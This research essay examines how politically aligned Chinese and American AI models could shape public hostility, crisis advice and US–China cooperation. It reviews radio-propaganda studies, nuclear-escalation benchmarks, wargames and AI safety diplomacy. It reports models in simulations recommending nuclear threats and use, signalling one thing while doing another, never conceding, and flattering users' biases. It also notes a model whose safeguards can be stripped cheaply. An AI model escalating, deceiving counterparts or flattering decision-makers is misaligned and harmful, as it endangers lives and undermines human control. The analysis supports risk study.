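In Croatia's 2007 election, reception of Serbian radio raised the vote for extreme Croatian nationalist parties by 2.6 percentage points, from a baseline of about 7%. It also raised the probability of graffiti offensive to Serbs in the village centre by 35 to 40 percentage points. About 3% to 4% of the people exposed to the radio changed their vote because of it, which is at the low end for studies of political media. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no effect.

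A laboratory experiment helped identify the cause. Croatian students listened to news and music in which only the songs and the last news item differed between groups. Those who heard Serbian public radio expressed more hostility to Serbs than those who heard only Croatian radio, though none of the news mentioned the war. One of the songs was about a paramilitary commander accused of war crimes. A less nationalistic Serbian station had a smaller effect.

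The village results are less certain than the headline figures. Sixteen villages is a small sample, and the effect of measured reception was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for the signal each village would have received over open ground. The effect of calculated signal strength remained significant with the same control. The researchers also found a similar pattern in the 2011 election but little sign of it in 2003, when workers were still repairing transmitters and many refugees had not returned.

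The Croats who heard Serbian nationalism became more nationalistic themselves rather than more sympathetic to it. Many had apparently tuned in for the music, much as someone today might choose a Chinese chatbot because it is free. By contrast, the Americans who warmed to their opponents after talking to a chatbot had agreed to hear the other side's case. Someone who asks for help with an essay and gets an unexpected lecture on Taiwan may react more like the Croatian listeners.

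Radio in Rwanda had a much worse effect. During the 1994 genocide, the station RTLM, which leading Hutu extremists had set up, called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates the station's effect using differences in reception caused by the country's hills. It compares how much of each village could receive RTLM with the number of people later prosecuted for violence there. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage was associated with 12% to 13% more participation.

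By this estimate, the station caused about 51,000 people to take part, roughly 10% of all participants. Another station that had not called for genocide had no such effect. RTLM also influenced people beyond its range. Among militia members, about 6,000 joined the violence because their own village had reception and about 16,000 because neighbouring villages did. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the broadcasts persuaded a small number of local leaders, who then recruited others in person.

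Other researchers think the radio had less effect than this suggests. Straus (2007), in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?*, examined the timing and content of the broadcasts and interviewed perpetrators. He concluded that RTLM was not a primary cause of the genocide and that its effects depended on the circumstances. FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence* summarises a later article questioning whether a map of radio coverage can show who listened. FIRE has an interest in the answer because it campaigns against restrictions on speech, but the question is a good one. If people in villages with a signal rarely listened, something else about those villages may explain the violence.

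Even if the estimate is correct, the case is quite different from war between states. RTLM's broadcasters told listeners that they could kill and loot without punishment. This could increase participation because a government was already organising the killing.

### When leaders answer to an angry public

Public hostility makes war more likely only if it affects what leaders do. It can do so when the public punishes leaders for backing down, a penalty political scientists call an audience cost. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) tested for audience costs in China with two survey experiments, one about a hypothetical dispute and one that reminded people of recent events. People disapproved more when their government explicitly threatened force and then did nothing. They approved of bluster, meaning vague threats the government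 didn't intend to carry out. Approval also rose when official statements presented restraint now as a route to success later.

These results make the effect of loyal chatbots hard to predict. A chatbot loyal to Beijing could make a retreat harder by reminding users of an explicit threat, or easier by explaining that patience will pay off.

Beijing has apparently used its newspapers and broadcasters to calm the public before. The University of Notre Dame's *The Dog That Barks* (2018) describes Frances Yaping Wang's research on 19 Chinese diplomatic crises over territory. China ran a loud media campaign about the 2016 South China Sea arbitration case, which the Philippines had brought against it. Wang argues that the campaign was meant to placate a militant public and prepare the way for a moderate policy. In *Authoritarian Propaganda Campaigns on Foreign Affairs*, Chubb and Wang (2023) ask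 whether authoritarian states publicise crises to mobilise, threaten, divert or pacify. They treat many of the competing explanations as complementary, so a loud campaign isn't enough to tell whether a government intends to fight.

Chatbots may be less useful than newspapers for this purpose. An editor can change a newspaper's position overnight. A developer can change the filters on its own service almost as quickly, but retraining a model takes longer. Nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. If a government spent years requiring models to present a territory as non-negotiable and then needed to negotiate over it, some of those models would still output the old position.

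### From radio to chatbots

Some of the radio evidence probably carries over to chatbots. As with radio, people can use a chatbot for other reasons and encounter politics by accident, and the content matters more than its source. A small effect on individuals can also change an election result or push a few influential people towards extremism. Chatbots can be more persuasive in conversation than a written message, which gives some reason to expect larger effects than radio had.

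But far fewer people are exposed. About three-quarters of the people surveyed in Croatian villages with reception said they listened to Serbian radio at least sometimes, whereas about 10% of people internationally use chatbots for news in a given week. If hostile models reached all of that 10% and changed the votes of 4% of them, as the radio did, they would change 0.4% of all votes. This comparison is rough, and reliance on chatbots is growing, but it suggests that the effect would currently be hard to distinguish from other influences on an election.

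The bias that audits found in Chinese models is also much milder than the content of RTLM's broadcasts, which called Tutsis cockroaches and demanded their deaths. It is mostly a negative tone, missing facts or official slogans.

Everyone in range of a broadcast hears the same message at the same time and knows that their neighbours have heard it too, which makes it easier to act together. A chatbot gives each person a separate answer that nobody else sees. The Rwandan spillovers depended on people recruiting one another, so a technology that people use alone may be worse at starting a riot even if it is better at changing one person's mind. A user can also question a chatbot and ask for the opposing case, which radio listeners could not do.

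A trial that assigned people to Chinese or American models could also measure their support for using force in a dispute between the two countries. Until someone runs such a trial, the link between divergent chatbots and support for war is an inference from evidence about other media.

### How far this reaches catastrophe

Most of the evidence concerns events far smaller than a global catastrophe. The disputes Gartzke and Gleditsch counted include quarrels over fishing, although their results were broadly similar when they used only deadlier conflicts. The Croatian study measured votes and graffiti in a region that stayed at peace.

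The bargaining model gives a reason to doubt that overconfidence alone would cause a nuclear war. Each side can put its probability of winning at no more than 1, so the two estimates can add up to at most 2. If the combined losses from war would exceed the value of the stake, as in the last row of the table, a settlement remains possible even when both sides are certain they would win. The losses from a nuclear exchange would far exceed the value of almost anything that states fight over.

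Leaders can still misjudge how destructive a war would be. They might expect a war over Taiwan to stay conventional, or expect the other side to give way before it became nuclear. A biased account of the rival's resolve is therefore more dangerous than a biased account of its army. Ordinary chatbot users don't make those judgements, but the officials who do may also consult models.

Standing may be a stronger motive for war than Fearon's calculation allows. Using a set of wars since 1648, Lebow finds that great powers fought for standing far more often than for security or material gain, and that the record doesn't support rationalist theories of war. If so, AI models that repeat stories about national humiliation and honour are a more serious concern. But Lebow also expects wars between great powers to become much rarer, because war no longer serves such motives well.

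Another cause of large wars is the commitment problem, which has little to do with the accounts that models produce. Two states may know of a deal that both prefer to war and still fight because one of them will be able to break it later. For example, a declining state may attack now because it can't trust a rising rival to keep its promises once the rival is stronger. Powell (2006) proposes commitment problems to address the limits of explanations based on secret information.

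*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that if one country seems close to building a system that would give it overwhelming power, its rival may strike first, because nothing could force the winner to keep promises it made beforehand. This danger would exist even if both countries used the same chatbot and agreed about every event in history. Differences between their chatbots could make it worse by giving each side more reason to assume bad faith.

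Hostile models are therefore most likely to contribute to a catastrophic war by helping a smaller clash escalate. After a collision between warships, for example, both governments might want to avoid further conflict while citizens on each side, partly informed by their own country's models, demanded an apology. Those demands could delay a settlement, leaving more time for another collision. The models would add only a little to the pressure from newspapers, politicians and social media, and the chance that any one incident would end in nuclear war is small. But even a small increase in that chance would matter because such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people.

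## What happens when AI models advise in a crisis?

During a crisis, officials have to judge quickly how far a rival will escalate. The American and Chinese armed forces are both acquiring language models that could help with that judgment.

### How armed forces use models now

The American military runs commercial AI models on its classified networks. Staff use some of them through Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir, to analyse intelligence and plan operations. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved all of Maven's work, and about 90% of all its classified AI work, from Anthropic's models to other companies'. Anthropic had wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon refused.

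Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that relying on a single model, whoever made it, had been a mistake because the leading model changes so often. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the spread of these tools to everyday work. One official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

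Evidence from China comes mainly from purchasing records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the records that congressional investigators found. In a January 2026 notice, the military asked for servers that could handle work with Qwen and DeepSeek as part of an "intelligent command information system". In May it asked for comments on a project to build software and AI agents with four Chinese model families on a network without internet access. The records show what the military wanted to buy, but the investigators did not identify a live operation in which it had used DeepSeek.

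China's military newspaper called it a "severe threat" that AI models may alter facts to match their users' biases, Liu (2026) reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. Political alignment could make this worse. An officer who expects Taiwan's government to give in quickly might get little warning from a model that both flatters its user and repeats Beijing's account of the island.

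### Where advice could enter a crisis

Suppose Beijing fears an American strike during a crisis over Taiwan and moves its mobile missile launchers out of their bases to protect them. Satellites spot the launchers, and Washington has to decide what the move means. A model could influence that decision without controlling any weapon. It could summarise the satellite reports, estimate whether Beijing is protecting the launchers or preparing to fire, list possible responses and draft a message to Beijing.

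An AI adviser may affect a crisis most through the list of responses it offers. Military planners usually give a leader several courses of action to compare, and the leader is unlikely to choose one that nobody proposed. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warns that models in advisory roles can shape which responses seem acceptable.

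Staff can also use a model to play the rival. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame in which people from NATO countries faced a Russian team run by AI. The AI put sustained pressure on the human players and affected how the crisis developed. If the model in such a game plays Russia as more timid or more reckless than it really is, staff practise against the wrong opponent.

AI models could begin to influence a crisis years before it happens. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes hundreds of runs of simulated conflicts, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. The first use of nuclear weapons tended to come when a side was about to lose the conventional war in the region, not when its survival was at stake. Exercises with human players led to the same conclusion. Planners who accept results like these may build them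 into war plans, along with any bias in the model.

### What the benchmarks found

The first large test of this kind of advice was Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues' *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025). Experts wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and the researchers swapped the countries in them to produce 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a state considers sending troops into a disputed border area to force new talks, and the model has to recommend either accepting the existing border or occupying the area.

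CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* tested seven models and found that they differed widely. When the only choice was whether to use force, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time and a small Llama 3.1 model about 45%. Qwen2, the only Chinese model tested, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro were both close to the Llama model. The models often recommended more escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising Russia or China.

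This last result is hard to interpret as loyalty, because an adviser that favours a state might urge it either to fight or to stay out of trouble. Most of the models were American, and they recommended more force to America than to its rivals, but a model's rate of escalation doesn't show which side it favours. All seven models are also long out of date.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) tested newer models, four of them Chinese and four American. In 76 of its 151 scenarios, a nuclear-armed state faces a crisis, and the model must recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The other scenarios cover arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Each model answered every version of every question five times, for about 380,000 responses in all.

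In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both of which are Chinese models. ERNIE also had the lowest share and GLM the highest when the models were advising China. Nearly all of the nuclear recommendations were for threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

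The models were also inconsistent. The table shows how often a model answered a question the same way all five times, and how often its five answers included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option.

| Model | Country | Same answer all five times | Nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 47% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | 72% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 47% | 21% |
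| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 36% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | China | 49% | 17% |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 31% | 34% |
| Qwen3 | China | 37% | 27% |

About 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers were to questions on which it also gave non-nuclear ones. An official who asked it once might therefore get a recommendation to threaten nuclear war that it would not repeat if asked again. Consistency doesn't imply caution, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

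The models' advice depended more on which country they were advising than on the wording of the prompt. Across all models, the nuclear options made up 31% of recommendations to North Korea and 10% of those to the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a possible nuclear strike changed a model's rate of nuclear recommendations by at most 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may reflect their actual nuclear doctrines. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers advising China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

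American recipients got the fewest nuclear recommendations here, but in the 2025 benchmark they got more escalatory advice than China or Russia did. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different models and different kinds of force. But they make it risky to say that models in general are hawkish on behalf of the West or anyone else.

A CSIS commentary published before the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026 treated escalation as a problem of Chinese models in particular. It cited a draft study in which DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time, and DeepSeek and Qwen most often advised states to acquire them. The benchmark that the study's team released in August gives this view much less support. Nearly every answer from every model opposed acquiring nuclear weapons, and Jensen and colleagues, citing the Chinese model ERNIE, decline to attribute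 the differences in escalation to where a model comes from.

All the questions in the nuclear benchmark were in English, but Chinese officers would presumably ask theirs in Chinese. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Reasoning in Chinese might also change how often models recommend one.

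### What happens when models play both sides

A benchmark tests models on one decision at a time, but in a real crisis each side reacts to the other. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

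On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

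Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or demonstrations, in 95% of the games, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated the slightly less extreme actions it had chosen.

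No model made a concession in any game, although eight of the possible actions were concessions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

Deadlines made escalation much more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in all of those with one. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports the same effect in a simpler game with different rules, based on 320 games played by four models. War broke out in 65% of the basic games and in every game in which the players knew exactly when it would end. It broke out in 42.5% of games when the players could communicate.

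Payne's games are a poor guide to how often real crises would turn nuclear. There were only 21 games, the prompts described one leader as tolerant of risk, and a model could win by taking territory. According to the RUSI commentary, the games are also too abstract to offer more than limited insight into real escalation. The games, played by three American models, are more useful as evidence of how models misjudge each other.

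### Have Chinese and American models faced each other?

No published test seems to have pitted a Chinese model advising Beijing against an American model advising Washington. The closest tests each leave out part of that situation.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared the choices of six models, including the Chinese model Qwen, with those of human participants in simulations, one of which concerned Taiwan. In the first round, the human playing the United States and Claude both sent ships through the Taiwan Strait to assert freedom of navigation. Qwen and the French model Mistral chose military exercises with allies, which the instructor had rated equally severe. Qwen's initial advice to Washington was therefore not noticeably more timid or more reckless than Claude's or the human's choice, but this result does not show how it would advise Beijing.

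Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, ran a much larger simulation of 3,604 games in which eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland. From the models' actions, they estimated how much weight each model gave to self-interest, fairness, legal norms and keeping commitments. The estimates for the Chinese models differed systematically from those for the Western ones. But every model became more escalatory when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. In English, most of that increase disappeared when the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future.

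China is not a player in that game, so the results can't show how loyalty to Beijing would affect a model's advice. A better test would run the same Taiwan crisis with two American models, two Chinese models and one of each, then swap the countries they advise. If a Chinese model's advice were more suspicious of Washington only when it advised Beijing, the model would be adapting to its role, but equal suspicion in both roles would mean the model itself was biased.

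### The same model or a loyal one on each side

Until someone runs that test, a comparison has to combine evidence from several experiments. The table uses the earlier example of Beijing moving its missile launchers to protect them.

| Step | Both sides use the same model | Each side uses a model loyal to its own state |
|---|---|---|
| Washington interprets the move | Any error in its model is also in Beijing's | Its model may treat a defensive move as preparation to attack |
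| Washington chooses a response | Beijing can ask its own copy what Washington's would probably recommend | Beijing has to guess, or test a public version of the American model |
| Beijing interprets the response | Both sides may expect the other to give way | Each side may get an account that blames the other |
| One side offers a way out | Both may overlook the same compromise | One model may suggest it and the other may dismiss it as a trick |

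An error shared by both sides' models is dangerous only if it makes each side underestimate the other's aggression. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 tended to make this error. If both capitals relied on a model with that bias, each might stand firm because it believed the other would back down, and this mutual optimism can remove the bargaining range. If the model instead overestimated the danger, both might retreat.

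The benefit of predictability is probably smaller than it sounds. Beijing's copy of the model would help it predict Washington's only if Beijing knew roughly what instructions and secret documents Washington had given its own copy. Even then, identical questions often produced different answers in the nuclear benchmark. But Beijing could ask its copy the same question a hundred times and estimate the odds of each answer, which would be better than a guess.

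Predictability can also invite aggression. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then acted with restraint. Its opponents came to treat escalation as safe, and it lost every open-ended game it played against another model.

Games between copies of the same model can end with or without the use of nuclear weapons. Two copies of Claude were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals. When GPT-5.2 faced Claude in the same type of crisis, the game escalated to the use of nuclear weapons. Which model the two sides shared apparently mattered more than whether they shared one, but there was only one such game per model, so chance could explain much of the difference.

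Results for a single model may not carry over to another game either. The simpler games each appear to have used one model for all the players. In those games, GPT-5 was the most warlike of the four models, ending 96.3% of its games in war. Its successor, GPT-5.2, was the most peaceful of Payne's three models when playing against itself.

The argument about loyal models is weakest at its first step, in which each model interprets the same signal in its own state's favour. Experiments have found related biases. Chupilkin found that American models rated a policy lower when China backed it, and in Bladon and Bent's tests, Qwen's answers favoured China over both fictional and real military incidents. But neither experiment tested how models judge what a rival intends to do next, which is what an official would need to know.

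Models can also misjudge each other when they have no political loyalty. When Claude's actions went further than its signals, GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-calibration, whereas Payne considers it a deliberate strategy. In another game, Claude was close to victory just before the deadline. It treated an earlier nuclear threat from GPT-5.2 as a bluff and predicted at most a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened an all-out strike and won. If models were loyal to rival states, each model's mistakes could consistently make the other side look worse.

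The two cases may overlap. Chinese military researchers have trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 80 papers and patents. One cyber-warfare unit used GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive computer code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries for use inside military networks. Systems built this way might inherit some of the American models' errors, as in the first case, and still favour Beijing's position on Taiwan, as in the second, although nobody has shown that this happens.

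### What human decision-makers change

In all these simulations, a model's choice becomes the state's action. In a real crisis, a president or general can reject the advice, ask for more evidence or telephone the other side, and most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. Wars were less frequent when models could communicate, which suggests that telephoning the other side is worthwhile, if results from a simple game apply to real leaders.

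People also make concessions, as John F. Kennedy did in 1962 when he secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement that ended the Cuban missile crisis. None of Payne's models made a comparable offer, so a leader advised only by them would have to think of one without help. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, or that there have been too few nuclear crises to show how strong human restraint is.

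Human control does less good if people simply accept what the model recommends, a tendency called automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public and found the military group less prone to it. Training in decision-making and in AI can apparently reduce the problem. But the paper warns that military procedures could instruct staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) doubts that China's armed forces can keep their promise to keep commanders in charge.

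The models' influence can also be good. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers to the nuclear benchmark's crisis questions, and advice like that might calm an angry leader. Staff with several models could compare the models' answers, and a sharp disagreement about the missile launchers would at least show that the evidence was ambiguous. This would work best if one model's answers did not reflect the government's view of the rival. The Pentagon's change to several suppliers gives it some variety, though all the models it has named are American.

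These checks take time. If US officials had ten minutes to decide whether the launchers were about to fire, they would not rerun the question or consult a second model, and they would have little chance to notice a bias in the answer. Deadlines also produced the most aggressive behaviour in the simulations, so time pressure may make the advice more dangerous while weakening human control over it.

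## Can states with divergent models still cooperate against catastrophe?

Any agreement on AI that might help in a crisis has to exist beforehand, because an official with ten minutes to interpret a missile movement has no time to negotiate one. Rival governments could agree to warn each other of accidents, test models for dangerous abilities in the same way, or limit how powerful a system anyone builds. These agreements require governments to mean roughly the same thing by "safe", which is harder when each aligns its models to its own politics.

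### When a safety test looks political

China's standard for AI services scores political and other risks together, and the American government's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek covered Communist Party narratives as well as jailbreaks. If an American agency invited a Chinese company to a joint safety test, the company could reasonably suspect its model would fail over an answer about Taiwan. An American company would have the same worry about a Chinese test. If both companies declined, neither government would learn whether the other country's models could help someone make a pathogen.

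Testers can leave politics out of their evaluations of a rival state's models. CAISI (2026), for example, measured only the capabilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The result was still unwelcome for DeepSeek. Its own figures put the model level with American models released about two months earlier, but on CAISI's benchmarks the model performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and keeps some of them secret so that developers can't train a model on the answers. But outsiders can't repeat a secret test, so a Chinese official who suspects Washington of talking down a competitor has no easy way to check the results. Removing the political questions makes a test less provocative but doesn't give a rival more reason to trust it.

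The November 2026 report on Chinese open-weight models by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China shows the extent of the suspicion. Its foreword warns that a company that adopts a model also takes on its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices", and that those developers increasingly answer to Beijing. The Select Committee's press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), likens reliance on the models to addiction.

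The report finds that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This is particularly awkward for shared testing, because anyone who believes it will not be reassured when a Chinese model passes a joint test. Officials in Beijing could say the same of American models. Of the five headings in the report's recommendations, one mentions allies and none mentions working with China. Congress is also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

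Most of the House report, however, concerns dependence on cheap Chinese products, capabilities copied from American models, and hacking. It describes a September test of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. An American developer found that the model could build complete hacking tools by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

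The committees treat this as a reason for Americans to be wary of Chinese models. It is also a reason to talk to Beijing, because a criminal could download the same models and use them against a bank in Shanghai.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that AI joined the agenda of US–China summits in 2023. The two governments held a dedicated dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

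In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out export controls on chips. China's commerce ministry counts what was apparently the same meeting as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

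Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and both governments published a list of results. The table separates the published results from what American officials have only said.

| Point | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Both governments' written statements, September |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written statements, September |
| A memorandum on crisis communication between the armed forces | China's written statement, September, as something still to be concluded |
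| The name "super intelligence" for the technology | The American written statement only |
| Testing before release and human oversight, as topics for the dialogue | A speech by Bessent, 10 November |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | A television interview with Bessent, 20 November |

The written statements are short. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the dialogue and the channel three sentences. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reports that both leaders agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The two governments were evidently able to agree on a channel for AI accidents without using a common name for the technology.

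To cooperate, states with divergent models may need a common definition of an accident. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American text doesn't define an incident. Public statements also don't explain who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

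Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models, which could leave a gap. In the earlier example of an American company's agent built on a Chinese model, each government might expect the other to report the accident. The gap has nothing to do with propaganda, and the two sides could close it with a sentence making both the developer's country and the operator's country responsible for giving a warning.

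*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 without a list of qualifying emergencies, and they still used it during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war. But a president knows when a war has started, whereas a company's engineers would probably be the first to notice an AI accident, and they need to know what to report to their government.

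Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They disagreed in public, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi calling for human control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI.

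In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" at one point and "major military actions" at another. Those are very different commitments, because the first would cover a drone dodging a missile. Neither government seems to have published a text that would settle which one they made, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither has explained how the understanding would work.

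The dialogue itself has made little visible progress. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent listed human oversight and pre-release checks on models as topics for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). China's public summary mentioned neither. The governments had promised an exchange in November but had announced no date by the 17th. There is no sign that it took place, unless the leaders' own conversation counted.

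### Are the powers converging on the worst risks?

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) is more hopeful. The commentary, which the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss institute, republished from Forbes in July, draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank. It argues that governments with very different politics worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks on vital systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and AI systems that their operators can't control.

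Governments are also choosing similar tools, according to the commentary. South Korean law and a Chinese framework both single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or more, and a bill in the US Congress would set a comparable threshold. China's Shanghai AI Lab requires tests for extreme risks before release. Trump signed an order in June asking agencies to design a scheme in which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. California and New York require companies to report serious safety incidents, within about 72 hours in New York, and Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reporting.

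This evidence doesn't fully support the commentary's title. Trump's scheme is voluntary, the bill in Congress is a discussion draft, and the Shanghai rules come from a laboratory. Two countries can also adopt the same rule because each fears the other, which doesn't commit either to restraint. The American order concentrates on cybersecurity, and the commentary mentions hostile states using advanced models for cyberattacks.

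The Chinese and American lists of dangers both include pathogens and loss of control, which suggests that states can agree about danger despite political divergence. Officials from the two countries apparently agreed on these risks without resolving anything about Taiwan.

Mass persuasion is the exception, because both governments can put it on a list without agreeing on whose persuasion is dangerous. Beijing could apply the term to a foreign chatbot that describes Tiananmen accurately, and Washington to a Chinese chatbot that leaves Tiananmen out. To agree on a treaty against AI manipulation, the two governments would have to choose one of these readings or define manipulation so narrowly that the treaty covered neither case, for example by banning only fake accounts run by AI.

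### Which safety work needs shared values?

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks a state takes when it works on AI safety with a rival. Joint research could make AI more powerful in general, give the rival a particular advantage, expose secrets, or let the rival sabotage something. Weighing four kinds of work against these risks, they judge cooperation less difficult on verification (confirming a claim about a system) and protocols (agreed procedures and standards). Sharing infrastructure, such as computers for experiments, is harder because a partner could use it for other purposes. Cooperating on evaluations is also harder because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain weapons knowledge.

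Verification suits rivals because it can be limited to checking what a developer has already claimed. To check a claim about a model's training data, an inspector needs only a yes or no, not new information about what the data included. Similarly, a method for proving how much computing power a training run used would probably not make anyone's models better.

Verification has its own risks. Inspectors in a data centre would see its security equipment, and a partner that helped design the checking software could hide a flaw and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in public and paying people who find flaws.

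Their ranking is about security, so it doesn't show where political values would get in the way. The table adds that question.

| Safety work | Do the two sides need shared political values? | What a state risks by taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm how much computing power trained a model | No | Revealing details of its chips and data centres |
| Protect models from theft | No | Revealing weak points in its own security |
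| Test whether a model can help make a pathogen | No | Revealing what it knows about biological weapons |
| Define a reportable AI incident | Only if the definition covers political content | Little, if the definition uses common knowledge |
| Limit mass persuasion by AI | Yes | Giving a rival some say over political speech at home |

Secrecy may stop the two governments from sharing tests for pathogens, even though their values don't conflict here, since neither wants a terrorist to have a new virus. They could instead compare only the results, or leave the open part of the work to scientists. In the EconoTimes article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, though he expects distrust to get in the way.

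Protocols reveal few secrets, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that they could become more politicised than other kinds of work because states use standards to advance their own interests. China's domestic standard already lists separatism as a safety risk. If negotiators started from that list, they would have to remove much of it before an American government could sign. An American draft that required "ideologically neutral" models would be no easier for Beijing to accept.

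Scientists have cooperated to some extent without their governments. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most such papers have no foreign co-author. China and the United States also took part in a 30-country scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, whose interim version appeared in 2024. States can agree more easily on what the research shows than on limits, but they need some shared account of the research as a starting point for negotiating those limits.

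### What the Cold War shows

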